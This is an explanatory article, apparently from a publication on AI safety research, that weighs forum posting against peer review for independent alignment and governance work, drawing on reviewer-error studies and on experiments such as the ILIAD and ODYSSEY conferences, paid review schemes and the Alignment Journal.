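Some people inside the community share the concern. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* argues that effective altruists have the wrong answers to questions such as how helpful peer review is and how well their forum works for finding the truth. It was written by a technical AI safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

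### Is peer review worth the wait?

The most common defence of the present arrangement is that it is fast, and a warning about a model is of little use once companies have replaced it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but a weaker reason to skip review. An author can post a preprint and then submit the same paper to a conference, so readers do not have to wait. Review does take the author's time, and someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend a month answering referees. Ruth has less reason to skip review. If her treaty has to last two hundred years, it would be well worth waiting six months to learn that she chose the wrong thirty examples.

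Defenders also point out that forum readers can be tougher than referees. In 2023 anonymous critics on the EA Forum published a long assessment of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They wrote that its public research, even taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, and they recommended internal peer review. Everyone could read the criticism, but Conjecture called the document "a hit piece" and declined to discuss it in detail. Forum critics, unlike a journal's referees, cannot make publication depend on an answer.

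Most posts get far less attention than that. A paper about a popular topic by a well-known researcher may attract several experts within a day, while Ruth's might get three friendly comments from people who know nothing about treaties. Forum discussion may also work as well as it does partly because little money depends directly on it. One commenter feared that if funders based grants on these discussions, people would comment to help their friends and hurt their rivals.

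Referees miss things. In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a medical paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same 882 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The publication Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly leave their reviewing to ChatGPT.

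However, a review process can make many mistakes and still be informative. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that papers rated more highly by referees at four economics journals later received more citations. And if each referee has a one-in-four chance of spotting a given error, as in Godlee's experiment, three referees working independently have a 58% chance of catching one that the author missed.

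A mathematician can check that Ruth's theorem follows from her assumptions, but deciding whether those assumptions describe real governments takes a different kind of judgement and is hard for any reviewer. This problem is common in alignment research, where a paper can be mathematically valid but irrelevant to the AI systems that people will build.

### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to compare the error rates, citations or replication record of independent AI safety research with those of university research. There also seem to be no figures on how often major conferences accept papers by independent researchers. Both sides therefore argue mostly from examples.

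The closest measurement is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it cannot show whether independent researchers are more insular than academics. Nearly all of the papers had been through conference review, which suggests that review has not been enough to bring the two groups together.

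A direct test would be affordable. Someone could take 100 forum posts and 100 conference papers on similar subjects, remove the names and pay the same specialists to look for errors. The Alignment Journal's organisers put the cost of reviewing a paper for a recent conference at about $850, so reviewing all 200 pieces would cost about $170,000, roughly what two researchers like Ruth need for a year. Authors may send their most careful work to conferences, which would make review look more effective than it is. Comparing each conference paper with the version first submitted would help show what the reviewers improved.

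### Building new kinds of review

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, have tried to combine the speed of a forum with the rigour of a journal. About 120 people attended the first conference, in August and September 2024. Each person who submitted a paper had to review two other papers, chosen at random.

The organisers admit in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. The first issue, with nine papers, took more than eight months, compared with the three months Hobbhahn gives for a conference. The organisers were still pleased with the number and quality of the papers, and decided to continue.

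The organisers of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing a public summary of an accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell how much of the early speed came from the money and how much from the deadline.

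The summaries seem to have worked well. In one, Daniel Herrmann warned readers that a paper on decision theory rested on strong assumptions and that its framework suited some theories better than others. A reader who knew only that the paper had been accepted would not have known this. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the wording, although the organisers had expected them to quarrel.

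Several of the same people then founded the Alignment Journal, which opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). Its organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. The journal posts papers publicly while they are under review. Any researcher can volunteer to review one, and an editor decides whether they are qualified. The review discussion stays confidential, so a junior reviewer can criticise a senior author privately.

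Under one proposed pay scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished in two weeks and with a summary, would earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

The organisers think an average of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

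Excellent reviews are hard to recognise. In an experiment at NeurIPS, researchers padded reviews with useless text, and people rated the longer versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. An editor who made the same mistake would pay double for a padded review. The organisers of the payment scheme expect some problems of this kind and say they will change or drop the payments if necessary.

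The Alignment Journal's senior editors include academics from MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as alignment researchers from outside universities, which should help with insularity. Its money comes from familiar sources. According to the journal, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support. Asked about money from AI companies, one of its organisers said that the risk of bias probably outweighed the benefit, but that the journal would consider donations from the companies' employees.

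The journal will leave much independent work unchecked. It favours theory and rejects without review any interpretability paper that only reports what someone found inside a model. Yet interpretability is one of the areas where academics complain that researchers reinvent existing work. When the journal was announced, its organisers said they did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, partly to keep its initial scope narrow. It does welcome refutations of published results.

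The journal is also unlikely to review work on AI governance for now, which probably rules out Ruth's paper. She might have more luck with The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, mainly in economics and policy, without being a journal itself. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (April 2026) suggested a possible faster and lighter process for AI governance. It also asked whether to go ahead with evaluating a post by the philosopher Toby Ord about the limits of a popular way of training AI, which he had published six months earlier and many people had already read and discussed.

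AI systems may make some checking much cheaper. The Alignment Journal's organisers think highly of one specialised service that reviews a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50, and have also pointed to Mirror, a fully automated journal for interpretability. Ruth could start with a review service like this and correct any problems it found.

Ruth could then pay a historian, a game theorist and a chip engineer $400 each to look for mistakes, for a total of $1,200, or 1.5% of an $80,000 grant. The historian would probably ask how she had chosen her thirty treaties. But she would be choosing and paying her own critics, and could ignore a report she disliked. A funder could make the reviews more credible by picking the three specialists, paying them separately and asking her to publish their reports with the paper.
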